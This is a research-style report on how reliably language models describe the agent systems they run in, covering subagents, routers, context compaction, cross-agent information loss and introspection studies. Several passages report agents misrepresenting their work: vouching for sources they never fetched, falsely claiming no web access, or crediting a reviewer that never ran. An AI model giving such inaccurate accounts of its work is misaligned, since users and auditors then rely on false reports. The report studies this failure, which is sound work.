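# How reliable are language models' descriptions of the agent systems they run in?

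## What a multi-agent system is and what a model can be asked about it

In a multi-agent system, two or more separately run copies of a language model work on one task, each with its own text to read. In some coding assistants and research tools, for example, one copy splits the job into parts, others do the parts, and the user gets a single answer. The user can then ask how many agents worked on the task, what each one did, and which model is replying. A language model can nearly always write a plausible reply, but the reply may be based on the system's real structure or on what the question seemed to expect, and the two can look the same to the user. No published controlled experiment has yet separated these two possibilities for questions of this kind. The evidence comes from related research on what models can report about themselves, how well agents' accounts match their logs, and how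 much a user's wording changes an answer.

### From a model to an agent

A language model takes in text and writes more text. The same model can run many times at once, and each run is called a *model instance*. An instance's *context* is everything it receives before it writes, including the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and earlier messages. Two instances of one model have the same training, but each has its own context and has no access to the other's unless software passes the text along.

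That software is the *harness*, an ordinary program that assembles the context, sends it to the model and acts on what comes back. A *tool call* is a request the model writes in an agreed format, for instance to search the web or run a program. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model writes again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, treats this loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome as what makes a system an agent. It calls a system multi-agent when more than one agent operates and the agents can affect what each other does or knows, whether through messages or a shared file. This is a little broader than the definition above, since it also includes agents of different companies that meet on the open internet with no common task.

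An agent often starts another agent through an ordinary tool call. The *lead agent* divides the task, launches the other agents, called *subagents*, and usually writes the answer the user reads. A *router* is software that decides which model answers a message, often without notifying that model.

### Four arrangements

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, has a lead agent and subagents. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, it comes with several kinds of subagent, including Explore, which searches code without changing it, and users can define more by writing a short file with a name, a description and instructions. The lead has the descriptions in its context, and when a task fits one of them, it writes a call to the Agent tool. The harness then starts a new instance with that subagent's instructions, which works in its own context and returns only a summary. The subagent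 may run on a different model from the lead. If the lead runs on Claude Fable, Explore runs on Claude Opus for users with an ordinary Claude subscription but on Fable for users who connect through Amazon Bedrock, so the correct answer to a user who asks which model searched their code depends on how they connect.

Workers can also message each other. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental version of this in Claude Code, which is off by default. A lead session starts several teammates, each a full session with its own context. Every agent has a mailbox, which is a file that the others write to, and most teams share a task list from which a teammate can claim the next piece of work. When the feature is on, any subagent to which the lead gives a name normally launches as a teammate, so a team can form when nobody asked for one. A user can also ask for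 a team and get subagents instead. Teammates and subagents appear in the same panel, so being listed there doesn't show which kind an agent is.

xAI sells a model that puts several agents on the same question in parallel and has a leader merge their findings. In xAI's *Multi Agent* the developer can choose between 4 agents and 16. In xAI's own programming kit the setting is a plain agent count. Through other interfaces the developer sets "reasoning effort" instead, and the higher levels bring in 16 agents where the lower ones bring in 4. Someone could quite easily configure sixteen agents while believing they had only asked for more thought. By default only the leader's tool calls and final answer come back.

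The last arrangement is a router in front of several models. Microsoft offers one in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. The developer sends a request to "model-router", which evaluates the prompt and selects a model from a pool to answer it. In a sample run, gpt-4.1-nano answered a prompt for a one-sentence explanation of a technical term. If the chosen model has a fault, the router passes the request to another. The pool also changes. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) reported that the pool had gained Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family and lost four older models, and that customers on the default settings received the new pool without redeploying.

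A router alone does not make a multi-agent system, since a single instance answers each message. But the router chooses which model answers, so the correct answer to "which model are you?" can change from one message to the next. Products can also combine the arrangements, and the coordinator need not be a model. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes Claude Code's "dynamic workflows", which leave the plan to a script that runs many subagents and checks their results against each other.

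For many AI products, the right answer to "how many of you are there?" is one. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connected agents to each other on purpose; coding tools were the main exception. When customer-service systems passed a query from one agent to a specialist, often only one agent was active at a time.

### What does not count as several agents

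Many large models have a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which the experts are sub-networks inside the layers of a single neural network. The name can make them sound like separate agents. *What Gets Activated* (2026) explains that a small gating network scores every expert for each token (a word or piece of a word) and activates only the few with the highest scores, typically between two and six. The layer's output combines the results from those experts, weighted by their scores. An expert has no context or task of its own, sends no messages, and can't be asked what it did. If a model answers "I consist of many experts working together", that may be accurate about its layers but wrong as a description of the agent system it runs in.

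The other source of confusion is a single model writing several characters' lines. An instance can write a debate between an optimist and a critic as easily as it can write a play, and models trained to reason at length do something similar without being prompted. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared the written reasoning of such models with that of conventional ones on 8,262 problems. A language model labelled the reasoning, and its labels agreed substantially with a human rater's. After adjustment for length, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 asked and answered its own questions more often than its conventional counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, by about 35 percentage points, and shifted perspective more often by about 21 points. A reader might count three or four voices in that text, all written by one instance.

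How far can the text alone tell a reader which of the two produced it? Sometimes not at all. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) contains a short proof that one model playing every role in turn can produce the same transcripts, with the same probabilities, as separate agents built on that model. The reasoning is simple. If at every step both set-ups give the same model the same instructions and the same history, the next message has the same distribution in both, and so by induction does the whole transcript. The proof needs three conditions:

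- the tools always have the same effects when given the same inputs;
- the choice of who acts next depends only on the visible history and the tools' outputs;
- the model picks its words by a fixed rule, or both set-ups share the same random draws.

It also assumes that the agents read a common history. Claude Code's subagents do not fit that assumption, because they mostly start with a fresh context and return a summary. A user who sees only the finished answer cannot check any of these conditions. To know whether separate instances ran, someone has to look at what the harness launched.

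### What the setup allows and what ran

"The structure of the system" can mean two things. The *configured structure* is the set of agents, roles and connections that the setup allows. The *executed structure* is the set of agents that ran on a given task, together with the messages that passed between them. In *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, a survey of how people design such systems, Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction between a reusable template, which exists before any input arrives, and the "realized graph", the structure a particular run used. They also define an execution trace, the step-by-step sequence of states, actions, observations and costs. A *run record* is a log of launches, messages and tool calls that the harness writes, not the model, and it is the natural place to look for the executed structure.

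The two structures may be the same in a fixed pipeline, but they differ when a model decides during the run which agents to launch. In OpenAI's multi-agent mode for developers, a root agent can create subagents, which can create their own. By default, at most three subagents may be active at the same time, not counting the root, but there is no fixed limit on their total number or the depth of the tree. A run under that default might use no subagents, three, or twenty in sequence, so a developer can't tell from the "3" in the settings how many agents worked on the task. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's engineers on early versions of its Research feature, built in 2025, which launched 50 subagents for simple queries. The later design started three to five in parallel.

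The rest of this report uses a small invented system as its running example. Its lead agent can launch four kinds of subagent: searchers, coders, reviewers and writers. It can launch any number of each kind, including none, and each subagent reports only to the lead. A user asks which of two charting libraries is faster. The lead launches two searchers, one for each library, and one coder, which writes and runs a speed test. It launches no reviewer or writer and answers the user itself.

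A user may want to know five things about this system, and the answer to each depends on which structure the user means.

| Question | Configured structure | Executed structure |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents? | One lead and any number of subagents, of four kinds | Four: the lead, two searchers and a coder |
| What roles? | Lead, searcher, coder, reviewer, writer | Lead, searcher (twice), coder |
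| How do they connect? | Any subagent reports to the lead | Three links, each between the lead and one subagent |
| Which model is speaking? | The model that the settings name for the lead | The model that in fact wrote the answer |
| Who did what? | No answer, since nothing has run yet | The searchers read about the libraries, the coder ran the test, the lead wrote the reply |

Four agents ran, including the lead, so someone who leaves out the lead will say three. The setup also has four kinds of subagent, so a model could answer "four" from its tool descriptions without paying attention to the run. A question about the number of agents has a definite answer only if it specifies whether to count the lead and whether it concerns this task or the system in general.

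Errors about roles can do more damage. Suppose the lead tells the user that a reviewer checked the coder's test, when no reviewer ran. The claim sounds right because the setup includes a reviewer and a careful team would have used one.

### Who relies on such descriptions

That user is now more confident in the speed test than the facts allow. People judging an answer are the largest group with a stake in these descriptions, and many of them mainly want to know which model they got. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, customers complained that a smaller model was answering instead of the one they had selected. Staff replied that account activity can temporarily limit access to some models and that the company could not give details of its checks. Providers have sometimes told users that they can ask the model itself. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT,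 wrote in a statement that ChatGPT "will tell you which model is active when asked" (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Developers ask about the system so they can find the source of errors. If the final answer contains a wrong figure, the fix depends on whether a searcher found it, the coder miscalculated it or the lead garbled it in the summary. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) notes that splitting work between agents makes a system's behaviour harder to trace to any single component and adds a channel between the agents. Security testers care about that channel because a hostile instruction can pass through it from one agent to the next. A tester outside the company may have little more to start from than the model's own description.

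When something goes wrong, auditors have to assign responsibility. Reid and colleagues call this attribution, and warn that with several agents the chain of actions may need to be reconstructed if the logs do not show it. An auditor with poor logs will be tempted to ask the lead agent what happened. In the example, if the lead credited an absent reviewer, the auditor would look for a failed check, when the actual fault was that no check took place.

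## What each agent can see of the system it belongs to

The lead agent can answer the auditor only from the text in its context and what it learned in training. Neither it nor its subagents can observe the system from outside, so the quality of a description depends first on what information reached the agent that gives it.

### Six sources of a description

The developer writes an agent's system instructions before any task begins. These instructions can give the agent a role, a name and sometimes the name of its model. In its multi-agent mode, OpenAI adds instructions for the root agent and the subagents, and names each agent by its position, so /root/reviewer/tester is a tester that the reviewer launched. Instructions mislead when they don't match the system. The sentence "a reviewer checks all code" stays in the context whether or not a reviewer runs, and a model name typed by hand becomes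 false when someone changes the model without updating the text.

Tool descriptions show the lead which agents it can launch. They are good evidence of how the system is configured, but they don't show what ran. They can also be wrong about the configuration. In Claude Code, a *fork* is a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation and the same tools as the agent that launched it. According to Anthropic, a fork at the nesting limit still has the tool for launching agents in its list, but calling it returns an error. An agent the developer defined can also be missing from the descriptions. If the file that defines a reviewer has a formatting error, Claude Code skips the file without reporting this in the session, so the reviewer the developer expects doesn't appear in the model's context.

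The best source in the context for what actually ran is the record of launches and replies. The lead wrote each launch itself, and the harness adds facts to the result, such as an ID for the new agent or, as Anthropic describes, a mark on the output of a subagent that ran out of turns. This record can lag behind events. Subagents in Claude Code run in the background by default, so the first result shows only that one has started, and its report comes in a later turn. The model's own notes can lag further. In a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, *"Parallel Build" runs finish subagent work but parent never marks plan todos complete*, a user complained that items on a plan stayed open after parallel subagents had finished them. The reply was that the parent agent gets a completion signal but no explicit instruction to update its list. If asked what was left to do, that agent might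 have listed work that was already finished.

An agent can also look up records that the harness keeps. Claude Code keeps each subagent's transcript in a separate file, for 30 days by default, and OpenAI's agents can call a tool that returns the current tree of agents with the status of each. Product documentation is a weaker source because it may describe a different version of the product from the one the user has.

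Training data can also be out of date. Claude Code's tool for launching agents was called Task until version 2.1.63, when it was renamed Agent. A model whose training data predates the change will describe the old version of the product unless its context contains current information. Training can still supply facts that change slowly, such as the fact that coding tools have subagents. It probably also gives the model an idea of what a typical team of agents looks like, including that it has a reviewer.

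The remaining source is the user's question. It may describe the system accurately, since the user may be looking at a panel of running agents or may have pasted in a log. But it may also contain a guess, and an agent can't tell which from the wording alone.

### The lead agent

In the charting example, the lead's context contains its three launches, the assignment it wrote for each subagent, and the three reports that came back, so it can count the agents and name their roles. It doesn't contain the subagents' intermediate tool calls and results. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* explains that these stay inside the subagent. In a sample session from Anthropic, with illustrative numbers, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and the lead receives a 420-token answer, plus a short note of token counts and duration. If the coder reports that it ran the speed test ten times, the lead can pass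 this on, but its context would look the same if the coder had run the test once and still reported ten.

An agent may also not see that other agents ran at all. By default, a Claude Code subagent can launch other subagents, down to three layers below the main conversation. In an interactive terminal session, only the top-level subagent's summary returns to that conversation. If the coder had launched a subagent, the lead would still count four agents when five had run. Scripted workflows can leave up to hundreds of agents out of view, because the script runs outside the conversation.

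In an agent team, the lead can't rely on getting a report from each teammate. According to *Claude Code Multi-Agent Internals*, an outsider's analysis of decompiled code, the harness marks a teammate idle when it finishes and may notify the lead, but does not return the results. The teammate has to send those in a message. Until it does, the lead has only the assignment, and could easily describe the work it asked for as the work that was done.

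The lead agent's context may not show which model a subagent ran on. If the lead chose a model in the launch call, its context includes that request. Otherwise the subagent's definition, an environment variable or the lead's own model determines the choice, and an organisation's list of permitted models can override it. The user can look up the actual model with the /tasks command. The lead's best evidence is the subagent's report, which opens with a notice if the subagent finished on a fallback model.

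### The subagents

A searcher sees much less. Its context starts with its own instructions, the assignment from the lead, its tool definitions and, for most kinds of subagent, the project's standing instructions. It does not include the user's conversation, the lead's instructions or the lead's tool results. In the example, the searcher is assigned to find speed data on one library. Its context doesn't show that the user wants a comparison, or that a coder is working on the same question, unless the lead included this in the assignment.

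The assignment also appears where a person's message would normally be. In the sample session, the subagent receives the lead's text "instead of a user prompt", and in the decompiled code, messages between teammates are also formatted as user messages. If a searcher's instructions never mention a lead, little indicates that a model wrote its assignment, so it may mistake the lead for a human user. A Claude instance has made this kind of mistake. The risk is probably greatest for subagents that developers define themselves, because Claude Code adds little to their instructions beyond details such as the working directory.

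Two subagents of the same kind can have different information about the system they share. In Claude Code, a subagent that can send messages also gets a list of the other named agents, but the list is fixed when the subagent starts. If the lead named the two searchers and launched them one after the other, only the second would have the other on its list. They could then give different answers when asked how many agents there are, even though each answer matched the agent's own context. A forked searcher would see everything the lead had seen up to the fork, but nothing added to the lead's context afterward.

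These limits are design choices. In OpenAI's multi-agent mode, subagents have the same coordination tools as the root, so a subagent can look up the whole tree. They also run the same model as the root, whereas a Claude Code subagent might be unable to tell which model its root runs. The agents in OpenAI's mode can read their messages to each other, but the developer can't, because the messages reach the developer's application in encrypted form.

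### A model behind a router

A router chooses a model before that model receives anything. The model then gets the user's message, but its context normally doesn't mention the router, the other candidates or the reason for the choice. This is an inference from the order of events, not an experimental result. A harness can change what the model sees. If it adds the chosen model's name to the instructions, the model can report the name, but still not why the router picked it. If a developer wrote one fixed name there, every model in the pool receives the same name, which is wrong for all but one of them.

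The model also cannot rule out a router, because its context looks the same whether a router or the user chose the model. A confident "there is no router here" is therefore no better supported than a confident "yes".

### When the context fills up

On long tasks, an agent can lose information it once had. When the conversation nears the limit of what the model can read, the harness has a model summarise it and continues from the summary, a process called *compaction*. The main risk, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), is that whatever the summary omits does not reach the model for the rest of the session. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction removes 90–99% of the tokens, with no guarantee that two runs will keep the same information.

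When Claude Code compacts a conversation, the system instructions survive unchanged and the project's main instructions are reloaded from disk. The subagent launches and replies are part of the conversation, so they survive only as far as the summary mentions them. The summary in Anthropic's sample session keeps the user's requests, the files examined, errors, pending tasks and current work. It doesn't list which agents ran, though a summary could. After compaction, the lead's context in the example might still list the four kinds of subagent it could launch, but not the two searchers and the coder it did launch. The lead would then have difficulty saying how many agents worked on the task.

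No published study seems to have measured how often launch records survive compaction. The nearest evidence is *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), in which coding agents rebuilt existing programs under three rules against cheating that appeared only in the first message. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. These counts come from only two programs, with a language model as judge. Progress on the programs survived better because the agents could re-read their own files. A launch record has one advantage over the rules, because compaction leaves the subagents' transcript files untouched and a lead that looks for them can recover what it lost. But *Beyond Compaction* (2026) argues that errors in a summary can't be detected from the summary alone, so the lead may see no reason to look.

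### The route test

An agent can know a detail of its system only if that detail reached its context or its training data. Anthropic similarly says that Claude Code's context window "holds everything Claude knows about your session". To test whether an agent could have known a detail, a reader can check which of the six sources could have supplied it to that agent, and whether it was still there when the agent answered. If no source could have, a correct answer was a lucky guess. Even when the detail was available, the agent may have overlooked or misread it and answered wrongly.

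One possible exception is that a model might detect something about itself from its internal workings, which experiments on introspection try to establish. That could help it answer "which model are you?" but would hardly help it tell how many searchers there are, because another agent's run affects the lead agent only through the text that comes back.

Here is the test applied to five questions about the charting example.

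| Question | Possible route | What the agent can know |
|---|---|---|
| To the lead: how many agents worked on this? | Its own launch calls | Four, if the calls are still in context and no subagent launched another |
| To the lead: did a reviewer check the speed test? | A complete list of launches with no reviewer in it | That it launched no reviewer; after compaction, a missing launch settles nothing |
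| To the lead: how many times did the coder run the test? | The coder's report, or its transcript if the lead can open it | What the coder reported, or what the transcript shows |
| To the lead: did a router choose you for this message? | None, unless the harness adds a note | Nothing; "yes" and "no" are both guesses |
| To a searcher: who gave you this job? | Its instructions, if they mention a lead | That it has an assignment, but without such a mention not whether a person wrote it |

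The question about the reviewer is harder than it looks because nothing in the context states that no reviewer ran. To work that out, the lead has to look through its launches, find none for a reviewer, and have reason to think the list is complete, even though its tool descriptions include an entry for a reviewer.

### What disappears between agents

Even when an agent can report to the lead agent, details can get lost. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, measured this for facts that agents find in documents, which reach the lead through the same kind of report as facts about the agent system. The researchers took 11 legal tasks in which agents review a collection of documents and write up the warning signs, and planted 73 contradictions by changing a number in some documents but not others. Three models did each task in three ways: working alone, having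 the option to launch workers, and having to leave all the reading to workers, each with its own share of the documents.

When the lead agent had to delegate to workers, the system read more but detected no more contradictions. The workers together read both conflicting numbers in 68.7% of cases, compared with 50.2% for a single agent, but both numbers reached the lead in only 24.4% of cases. The final report flagged 13.2% of the contradictions, compared with 16.2% for the single agent. That difference is small and reported without a margin of error. The drop from 68.7% to 24.4% is much larger and appeared in all three models.

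This is probably because a worker that has seen only one version of a number finds it unremarkable and leaves it out. When one worker had read both versions, the system flagged 34.2% of the contradictions, compared with 22.5% for a single agent on the same cases. When different workers had read the two versions, the system flagged 10.0%, compared with 18.9% for the single agent. The cases were grouped by what the agents themselves had read, so the groups may differ in other ways. The required arrangement also changed several things at once, since it divided up the documents and barred the lead agent from reading them.

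Suppose a user asks the lead in such a run whether its agents came across any conflicting figures. The lead could answer "no", and everything in its context would support that answer, even though two of its workers had read them.

The optional arrangement had the best detection rate, 24.2%. Under it, Claude Haiku 5.5 launched workers in all 22 of its runs, GPT-5.6 Luna in 9 of 22 and GPT-6 Luna in 10 of 22, so the same configuration produced quite different structures in practice.

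### What passes unchecked

The information that does reach an agent may be false. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) examined more than 2,500 recorded runs in which agents with private files and separate sandboxes had to cooperate or negotiate by message. Agents sometimes redid a calculation, but the researchers found no case of an agent fetching a document or querying a source again to test another agent's factual claim. One lead agent filed its answer with the remark "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions", although it had fetched none of the pages itself and was relying on text that another agent had quoted to it.

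Some of the false claims were about the system. Because its browser tool was off, one agent reported that it had no web access, although it could retrieve pages through shell scripts. Such false reports spread to the other agents and discouraged further attempts. In a legal task, an agent listed an expert's report as "not provided" without ever contacting the agent that held the file, though it could have asked. Whether agents contacted each other depended mostly on whether the task's wording named the documents that others held. Having a directory of agents mattered much less.

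These agents worked for different people or organisations, sometimes with opposed interests, whereas the subagents in the charting example all serve one lead. One would expect them to be more suspicious of each other than members of a team, yet they accepted each other's claims without checking. Software did most of the tagging of the runs and people reviewed only part of it, so the tagging may have missed some checks that the agents did make.

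Claude Code's harness labels a subagent's report as the subagent's words and scans it for text that imitates instructions, but it does not check whether the report is true. If the coder writes "test reviewed" after glancing over its own code, the lead receives those words unchanged and may tell the user that a reviewer checked the test.

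## Whether models can report facts about themselves

Introspection is the one exception the route test left open, and it might help a model answer "which model are you?". Experiments show that some models can sometimes report a change researchers made inside them. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this ability, and it seems to have little to do with how models arrive at their own names.

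### What counts as introspection

A *self-report* is any statement a model makes about itself, its actions or the system it belongs to. It is *introspection* if the internal state it describes caused the model to report that state accurately. It is *confabulation* if the model gave a plausible account without access to the facts and without intending to deceive. The wording can be identical, so a reader can't tell the two apart from the text alone.

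Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions:

- Accuracy: the description must be true. Models fail this when they claim knowledge they don't have.
- Grounding: the description must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is right, but perhaps only because its developer trained it to use those words.
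- Internality: the influence must not pass through the model's own output. A model might work out that someone has manipulated it by rereading its strange replies, but any other reader could do the same.
- Metacognitive representation: the network must register a fact about its state before putting it into words. If researchers stimulate a network so that it tends to write "love", the reply "I am thinking about love" may be nothing more than that tendency at work.

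Lindsey's evidence on the last condition is all indirect. Comsa and Shanahan, as *Don't Ask* (2026) summarises them, require only a causal connection between the state and the report.

In the charting example, the lead's answer "four agents" does not meet Lindsey's conditions, even when the lead gets it right for a good reason. The answer is accurate and depends on the three launches, but the lead gets it by reading the record of them in its context, and any other reader of that text could count them too. The answer is just as useful to a user who wants to know how many agents ran.

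### Changing a model from the inside

As a model processes text, each layer of its network represents every token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations on prompts about other words to get a pattern for "bread". He then added this pattern to the activations at one layer while the model answered a different prompt. That prompt explained that a researcher might inject "thoughts", and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. In control trials, Lindsey used the same text but injected nothing, so the model could not tell from the text whether a thought had been injected.

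Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, performed best. At the most effective layer and strength, Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before writing the injected word, so it couldn't have noticed the injection by reading that word in its own reply. The production models made no false reports in 100 control trials. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards saying yes can't explain the result.

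Opus 4.1 failed in various ways in the other 80% or so of trials. In one trial with "ocean" injected, it denied that any thought had been injected and added that the ocean remained calm. Its successful replies often included extra details, such as that the thought felt "overly intense". Lindsey could not check these details and suspects they are embellishment. He calls the ability highly unreliable.

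Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how a report of this kind arises in Google's open model Gemma3-27B. They found a group of internal features that push the answer towards "no" by default. An injection activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which suppress the "no" features. When they reset the "no" features to their normal values during an injection, the share of trials in which the model reported a change fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

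The default "no" comes from training. Before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Training can also make the "no" too strong. When Macar and colleagues removed an internal direction that drives refusals, detection at a weaker injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training can therefore lead a model to deny an injection even when its network contains evidence of one.

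### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

When Lindsey injected random patterns with no known meaning, at greater strength, Opus 4.1 still reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials. Models' words for such patterns included "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania".

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found the same split between detecting an injected concept and naming it on a much larger scale. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies at the best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Qwen's other wrong guesses were still more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

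Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model registers that something is unusual and then fills in the content with a default. If it had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses would probably be near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". When the researchers made the injected word appear earlier in the conversation as if the model had written it, the model named the word correctly up to 17.7 percentage points more often and detected the injection up to 11.4 points more often. Macar and colleagues also found that detecting and naming rely on largely separate parts of the network.

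Even the detection result of 53.9% is weaker evidence than it appears. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At one setting where it answered "yes" clearly more often about itself, it also claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands. At such settings, Qwen reported injections more often than it made these absurd claims, and Lederman and Mahowald count that difference as evidence.

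### Is noticing something odd enough?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the standard experiment can't show whether a model detects that its activations were altered or only that something is unusual, because both are true in exactly the same trials. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept, but its activations were left unaltered. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both passed the original test with few false reports, frequently reported an injected thought in the new trials too. When the researchers offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

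Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predict labels calculated from their own activations. In one, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, the label described how strongly a model held to a remembered fact when the prompt contradicted it. Llama 3-70B predicted its own label correctly 46% of the time. A simple classifier that saw only two of the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50%. For Gemma 3-27B the figures were 48% and 57%. The models could therefore have succeeded without any access to their internal states, since the label can be predicted about as well from the input alone.

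The disagreement is partly about the definition of introspection. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the network represents its own states as states, as some computer programs can inspect their variables as well as use them. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly is introspection if the anomaly is internal, it causes the report, and the report is more than a direct translation of it into words. On that view, Singh's extra trials show that the models are bad at telling where an anomaly came from. But a user would need a self-report to identify that source correctly, so even a report that responds to a real anomaly would still need checking.

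### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model can also fail to report a change that is plain in its activations. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. He altered their activations while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, asked whether their computation had changed, and compared their answers with those from sham trials with no alteration. He scored the models by AUROC, the probability that their answers rank a random altered trial above a random sham trial, so 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.5007 in the largest set, which had 11,216 pairs of trials from two of the models. A smaller set covering all eight models also showed no ability to detect the changes.

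Some models gave the same answer in all or most trials, whether or not a change had been made. In the eight-model set, Qwen2.5-7B reported no change in every trial with a usable answer, while Mistral-7B reported a change in about 95% of altered trials and 90% of sham trials. A simple classifier reading the activations could still tell altered trials from sham ones, with 95.8% accuracy for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral, so the information was present in the activations. Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen to report such changes, and the copy then got all 200 test trials right.

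Qwen's stated confidence partly reflected whether a trial had been altered. It averaged 0.86 when the model answered "no change" in sham trials and 0.62 when it gave the same answer in altered ones. Confidence scored 0.647 as a measure for telling the two kinds of trial apart. A second model, GLM-4-9B, showed a weaker relation between its confidence and whether its answer was correct, with a score of 0.587. Ferrara treats that result as only suggestive because he picked out the two highest scores among eight.

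The models' size probably doesn't explain this failure, since Zou and colleagues got positive results from models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a text and asked which one, with "none" as a further option. The three models chose the right position in 54%, 44% and 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. Zou and colleagues had tuned the injection layer and strength for each model and kept the concepts that worked best in preliminary trials. They also asked for a position, whereas Ferrara's main test asked for a yes or no. Any of these differences might explain the different results. The positive results also depended heavily on how the positions were labelled. Llama's accuracy fell from 72% when the labels were digits in order to 27% when they were number words in shuffled order.

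In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested whether the open model OLMo 3 32B could identify which of nine numbered sentences they had altered, at different stages of its training. Early in training, a simple classifier could find the altered sentence from the model's activations 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of training, the classifier's accuracy was 99.1% and the model's was 89.6%. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the classifier reached 37.2%. The architecture therefore leaves a trace of the change, and training teaches the model to use it. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can pass this test by picking up an easy signal, without any general ability to inspect itself. When they made the change at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the fully trained model's accuracy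 dropped to 37.7%.

### An internal sign of a faithful report

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tested whether a model can describe preferences that it has learned and acts on, which is closer to ordinary use than reporting an injected pattern. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 characters, each with hidden weights on five attributes of a product. For example, Gregor Samsa was choosing a washing machine, and noise might matter a lot to him and price very little. The researchers drew the weights at random, so the model couldn't describe them by guessing what a typical buyer wants. They never trained it to report the weights.

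Early in training, the model's choices already followed the hidden weights well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The model therefore acted for a while on preferences that it misdescribed, and its reports improved without any practice at reporting. Smaller models learned the choices about as well, but their reports did not improve in the same way.

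Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a difference inside the network. They trained 32 pairs of small add-on modules, each pair on the same character, so that both modules chose well but only one reported faithfully. They estimated how much each part of a module contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contribution had an average similarity of 0.34 in the faithful modules and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones. Faithful reports seem to draw more on the parts of the network that make the choice.

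This method doesn't require anyone to know whether the report is true, which would make it valuable for claims that nobody can check. It isn't ready for that use because the two groups' scores overlap, so it can distinguish groups of models but can't certify an individual model. It has also been shown to work only for simple preferences in small add-on modules. The researchers add that a faithful module with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right description through some process unconnected to the choice.

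### "Which model are you?"

Models can be wrong even about facts simpler than their preferences, such as their name. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) questioned 16 models indirectly about their name, developer and developer's country, in 90 or 120 conversations each. The strict error rate, which counts only conversations in which the model directly claimed a wrong identity, ranged from 0 to 82%. MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rate, while GPT-5.4-Nano, Grok-4.1-fast and Llama-3.3-70B were at or near zero. Models that claimed the wrong developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

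The rate can change a lot between versions. It fell from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest, but didn't test, that the developers trained the newer versions more firmly in their identity.

These rates don't predict how often an ordinary user would get a wrong name. Krishna and Jain chose indirect questions because they expected models to do adequately when asked directly. Another model judged the answers, and a manual check of some answers found that it inconsistently separated direct claims from hedged ones. But the problem isn't confined to their questions, since *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI.

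Identifying the developer is also easier than identifying the exact model. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave the correct model family in 314 of 320 trials but never gave their exact names. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists a similar case, in which GPT-4 called itself GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The answer "Claude" would be correct, but it wouldn't tell a Claude Code user whether Opus or Fable searched their code.

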